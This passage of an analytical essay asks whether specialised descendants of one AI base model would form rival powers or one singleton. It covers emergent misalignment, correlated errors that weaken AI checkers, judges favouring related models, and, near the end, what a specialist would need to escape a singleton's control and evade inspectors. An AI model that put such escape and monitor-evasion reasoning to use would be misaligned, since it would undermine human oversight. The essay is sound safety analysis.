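The copies usually exaggerated the leanings in their training data, but did so less when they reasoned before answering. On questions the training had not covered, their opinions moved in the same direction but by less.

Developers can create such differences without intending to. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned the same small Llama model separately on two popular datasets and asked it about immigration. Training on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Training on a synthetic set of everyday tasks raised it by only 1 point, but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15 points. Later training on preferred and rejected answers changed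 little, because both kinds usually expressed much the same values.

#### What stays from the base

Other traits depend more on the base model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". The researchers fine-tuned two base models on each of two datasets to compare models that shared a base with models that shared only their fine-tuning data. The biases grouped more clearly by base. On a scale from -1 to 1, where higher scores mean more distinct groups, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so even the base left much of the variation unexplained.

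The base also influences reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a language model on human preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preferences. When they scored one-word answers to "what is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Google's Gemma ranked forms of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama preferred "Freedom".

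When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, the gap between those built on Gemma and those built on Llama narrowed early in training and then levelled off. It took about 100,000 human comparisons to largely remove that gap, and even that many did not close the gap between models built on Qwen and those built on either of the others. If there were only one lineage, the specialists and their graders would probably share a base model, so training would tend to reinforce that model's leanings.

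These results are compatible, because fine-tuning can strongly change the opinions it targets but is more likely to leave other traits close to the base model's. Specialists could therefore disagree about the questions their developers cared about while sharing assumptions that no developer had noticed.

#### Unintended changes

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its behaviour on very different ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a safe chatbot to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues produced it with several narrow datasets, including risky financial advice. In most cases, the better a model learned the narrow data, the worse its general behaviour became. Changing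 the training schedule did not produce a model that learned the financial advice equally well but behaved much better elsewhere.

The fine-tuned models retained little of the original model's pattern from before any safety training. Across questions, their harmlessness scores correlated with the original model's at about 0.30 on average, which accounts for roughly 9 percent of the variation.

Emergent misalignment could give specialists goals that differ from their parent's, but not necessarily from one another's. Insecure code and risky financial advice have little in common, yet training on either can make a model more harmful in general. A coding specialist and a financial specialist might therefore develop similar faults and be poor checks on each other.

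Training on another model's output can also spread values. Liu and colleagues trained smaller student models on the output of teacher models with strong political leanings. The training used ordinary tasks with no opinion questions, yet the students acquired the leanings. This resembles subliminal learning, but the students came from three model families, two of which were different from the teachers' family.

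None of these experiments measured what a model would pursue if it had power. A model that picks the Republican answer in a survey may do nothing to help Republicans. Identical values also don't always prevent conflict. Two copies that are both instructed to win a contract for their owner are rivals if they have different owners. To form the kind of singleton that Bostrom describes as arising from shared values, copies would have to agree on what should happen in the world, not just each want their own side to win.

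### Failures that coincide

Suppose one specialist writes software for a power grid and two others check it for dangerous faults. Each checker misses a fraction $p$ of the faults. If the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the fraction that both miss is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p=0.1$ and no correlation, 1 percent of faults get past both checkers. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent do. With a correlation of 1, 10 percent do, because the second checker catches nothing that the first misses.

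Related models do tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and asked how often the two gave the same wrong answer. The figures for pairs of average accuracy come from their regression:

| Pair of models | Same wrong answer |
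|---|---|
| Guessing at random among the wrong answers | 13% |
| Different companies and architectures | about 40% |
| Same company and same architecture | about 54% |

Models with the same architecture are not necessarily related, so descendants of one base probably have more in common than the last row suggests. In another dataset, a Llama model that can read images gave the same wrong answer as its text-only relative 97 percent of the time. But Meta added vision without changing the text model's weights, so this is almost a comparison of a model with itself. A heavily fine-tuned specialist should differ more.

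The table also shows that unrelated models are far from independent, partly because more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answers. In the dataset with the Llama pair, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often, whereas coming from the same company added only 2 points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. Their measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

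$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would. Two models that are each right on 80 percent of five-option questions would agree 65 percent of the time if they were independent. If they actually agree 79 percent of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.4. More capable models had higher $\kappa$, so separate ancestry may offer less protection against shared mistakes as models improve.

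A newer result is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Even forecasters with nothing in common would have correlated errors by this definition, because they face the same surprises. Suppose every event were a coin toss, and each model's forecasts scattered independently around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would still correlate at

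$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.04}\approx 0.86.$$

The reported correlations therefore don't show how many mistakes the three models share beyond the unpredictability of the events.

Shared judgements can make separate decision-makers act like one. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be due to error. But when one model wrongly rejected an applicant, the others would often have rejected them too.

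Descendants also inherit their base model's weakness to certain prompts, so one successful attack could disable or take control of specialists belonging to many owners.

#### Do models favour their relatives?

Language models tend to grade similar models more generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent correct, although on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. Even when accuracy was accounted for, each judge's scores correlated with its similarity to the models it judged, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

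Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. This could happen without loyalty, because a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct in another model's work, whether or not it recognises the other model as a relative.

Which explanation is right matters for a balance of power, because a model that shares its relatives' mistakes is bad at inspecting them, while one that knowingly protected them would be in a coalition with them. Grading tests can't distinguish the two. A better test would give a model clear evidence that another system had broken a rule, and vary only whether the model believed that system was a copy, a relative or unrelated. If the model reported unrelated systems more often than copies, shared mistakes could not explain the difference.

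### Leverage between two specialists

Suppose one descendant runs power stations and another runs chip factories, and they have different owners. The factories need electricity, and the power stations need chips for their control systems. Together they earn 100 units a month. If each side's fallback is what it could earn without the other, and they share the gains from cooperation equally, the power stations' owner receives

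$$u_P=d_P+\tfrac12\,(100-d_P-d_C),$$

where $d_P$ and $d_C$ are the fallbacks of the power stations and the chip factories. The chip factories' owner receives the rest.

| Situation | Fallback: power | Fallback: chips | Income: power | Income: chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both would soon be in trouble | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| The power stations have spare chips | 80 | 0 | 90 | 10 |

In both situations, each side depends on the other because each gains from cooperating. But in the second situation, the owner of the power stations has nearly all the leverage. The second is also more realistic, because a blackout stops a chip factory at once, while a power station can run for years on the chips it already has. The owner of the factories could restore some balance by building its own generators.

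A replacement is also easier to find with more time. While the power stations use up their spare chips, their owner could fine-tune the shared base model to run a new factory. Shared ancestry therefore weakens step 3 of the optimistic argument, because anyone with the base model has a head start in replacing any of its specialists.

The factory would be much harder to replace than the model that runs it. The same is true of private medical records or a licence to treat patients. Whoever owns these things has the leverage, and that may not be the model. A specialist has leverage of its own only if it can refuse to work and its owner can't retrain it to comply.

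Some dependence is one-sided from the start, like that of a safety filter on the models whose output it checks.

### How a winner could prevent rivals from emerging

Even if a split could create rivals, a lineage's controller might not allow it. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges. It could also change which traits spread in a population. The controller of an AI lineage could reward differences in skill and withdraw computing power from any model that showed signs of disloyalty.

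Bostrom also describes how a singleton could begin without a ruler. A moral code could tell its followers to favour one another, and once enough agents followed it and could enforce it, the rest would gain by joining. If descendants of one base model favoured relatives that kept the same rules, they could become more united even as their work grew more specialised.

#### Armies of identical copies

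Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed a way to ensure the loyalty of copied emulations (software copies of human brains). An organisation could test one emulation exhaustively, save its state and make billions of copies to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. It would delete each copy after a short period of work and start a fresh one from the saved state, so the copies would have little time to change their values. Shulman calls a group of copies that accept this arrangement a superorganism.

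Current language models already work somewhat like this. Each conversation normally starts from the same weights, and the model keeps nothing from it unless the operator gives it a memory or trains it on the transcript. An operator that wants identical, short-lived copies therefore needs no new technology to make them, but it still needs a way to test whether the original is loyal.

Shulman expects competition to favour superorganisms. They could be more productive, since each copy would start at peak performance, and they would have less to fear from war. If retaliation would destroy 90 percent of an attacker's population, self-interested individuals would regard the attack as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies.

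He also explains how several superorganisms could merge into a single power. Two that distrust each other could set up joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. Regularly resetting the inspectors would prevent them from carrying away military secrets, so each side could safely let them look at everything. With enough such agreements, the superorganisms would form a singleton, so separate lineages could stop being separate centres of power even if their goals differed.

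#### Error correction

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years or longer. Part of their argument is that digital information can survive indefinitely if an institution stores several copies, compares them and repairs any that have changed. Suppose that each copy has an independent chance $q$ of becoming corrupted between two checks. The chance that at least two out of three copies are corrupted at the same check is

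$$3q^2(1-q)+q^3.$$

If $q$ is 1 percent, this is about 0.03 percent. With five copies, the chance of losing the majority falls to about 0.001 percent.

The calculation makes random decay look easy to correct, but a goal can be lost in other ways. Error correction preserves any fault in the original weights. Comparing copies won't reveal a change if an attacker alters all of them at once. Even unchanged weights can produce unexpected behaviour in a situation that nobody has tested.

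### Why control might weaken

A controller can't delegate work without giving up some decisions. A model that runs a hospital, for example, has to respond to an emergency before the controller can approve each step. This discretion alone isn't independent power. A bank's branch managers decide on loans but can't overrule its directors. Discretion becomes more dangerous to the controller when a local model also holds something the controller can't easily take back, such as weapons or a data centre.

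Copies may also change as they learn on the job. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that when parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may diverge too, and finding and correcting the differences could be expensive. Resetting the copies prevents this but erases what they have learned. For example, a hospital model that needs a month to learn how its wards work would never learn this if it were reset every day.

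Hanson adds that a single emulation used for every task would lose to specialists, and that there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned. Merging is easier for language models because developers can use adapters or distillation, but the developers' tests can miss a change in values.

A model's opinions are easy to change, so specialists could drift, but a controller could also try to correct them with more fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of ordinary fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of answers could bring all their politically slanted copies back to neutral. However, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers left much more of the old leaning in place, and after some sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture of answers restored the balance.

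A model's history could also affect how easily someone else could change its loyalties. Liu and colleagues compared models that had leaned Republican since the first stage of training with Republican-leaning models that had started out neutral. An intervention designed to override their preferences without changing their weights flipped 2 percent of answers in the first group and 10 percent in the second. Two specialists that pass the same loyalty test might therefore differ in how well they would later resist a rival's influence.

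Hanson also doubts that shared values matter as much as Shulman thinks. Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, while property rights, contracts and trade let people with different values cooperate. Species and human organisations have usually enforced loyalty on a small scale and much less on a large one. Hanson therefore expects groups of like-minded copies to be somewhat larger than today's organisations, but not to cover the world. This argues against competition producing a singleton, but it is weaker once a singleton already controls the computing power, because the singleton then no longer has to be more efficient than any rival.

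The strongest obstacle to central control is probably that many owners may hold the weights. Resets and loyalty tests work only on copies that the controller runs. Once outsiders have the weights, they can fine-tune them for their own purposes, and nobody can be sure of recalling every copy. But having many owners would divide power even if they all ran the same model, so it doesn't support the idea that specialisation divides power.

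### A market winner and a true singleton

The four conditions give different answers depending on what it means for one lineage to win.

| Condition | Market winner with many owners | True singleton |
|---|---|---|
| Separate control | Yes, unless the owners share a supplier that can cut them off | No |
| Different goals | Likely, because the owners want different things | Only where the singleton allows it or fails to notice |
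| Separate failures | Only partly, because the models share a base | Only partly, for the same reason |
| Survival without the others | Depends on each owner's chips, power and range of models | Only if the singleton has let a part become self-sufficient |

In the first case, several centres of power exist before any split. Specialisation might make them a little safer by reducing the number of mistakes they share, but it could also make them less independent. An owner with a general model can do its own coding, legal work and engineering if other owners turn hostile, while an owner with only a medical model has to buy those services from somebody else. If the few owners of essential specialist models can go without trade for longer than their customers can, a split into types could leave fewer independent powers than before.

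An owner could avoid that risk by keeping a copy of the general base model and enough chips to run it. It would then use specialists only because they were cheaper, so the most independent owners might be those that could do without them.

Under a true singleton, a new type would not become a separate centre of power unless it escaped control. To escape, it would need to obtain computing power that the singleton couldn't withdraw, develop its own goals, avoid detection and support itself afterwards. A careful singleton could make this harder by keeping every specialised type dependent on it, for example by never letting the model that runs the power stations also control a supply of chips.

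Shared failures could still help such a specialist escape. If the singleton's inspectors came from the same base model as the specialists they watched, the inspectors might all miss the same warning signs. Inspectors from an unrelated lineage would probably miss fewer of those signs, but a singleton that had eliminated every other lineage would have to train them from scratch.
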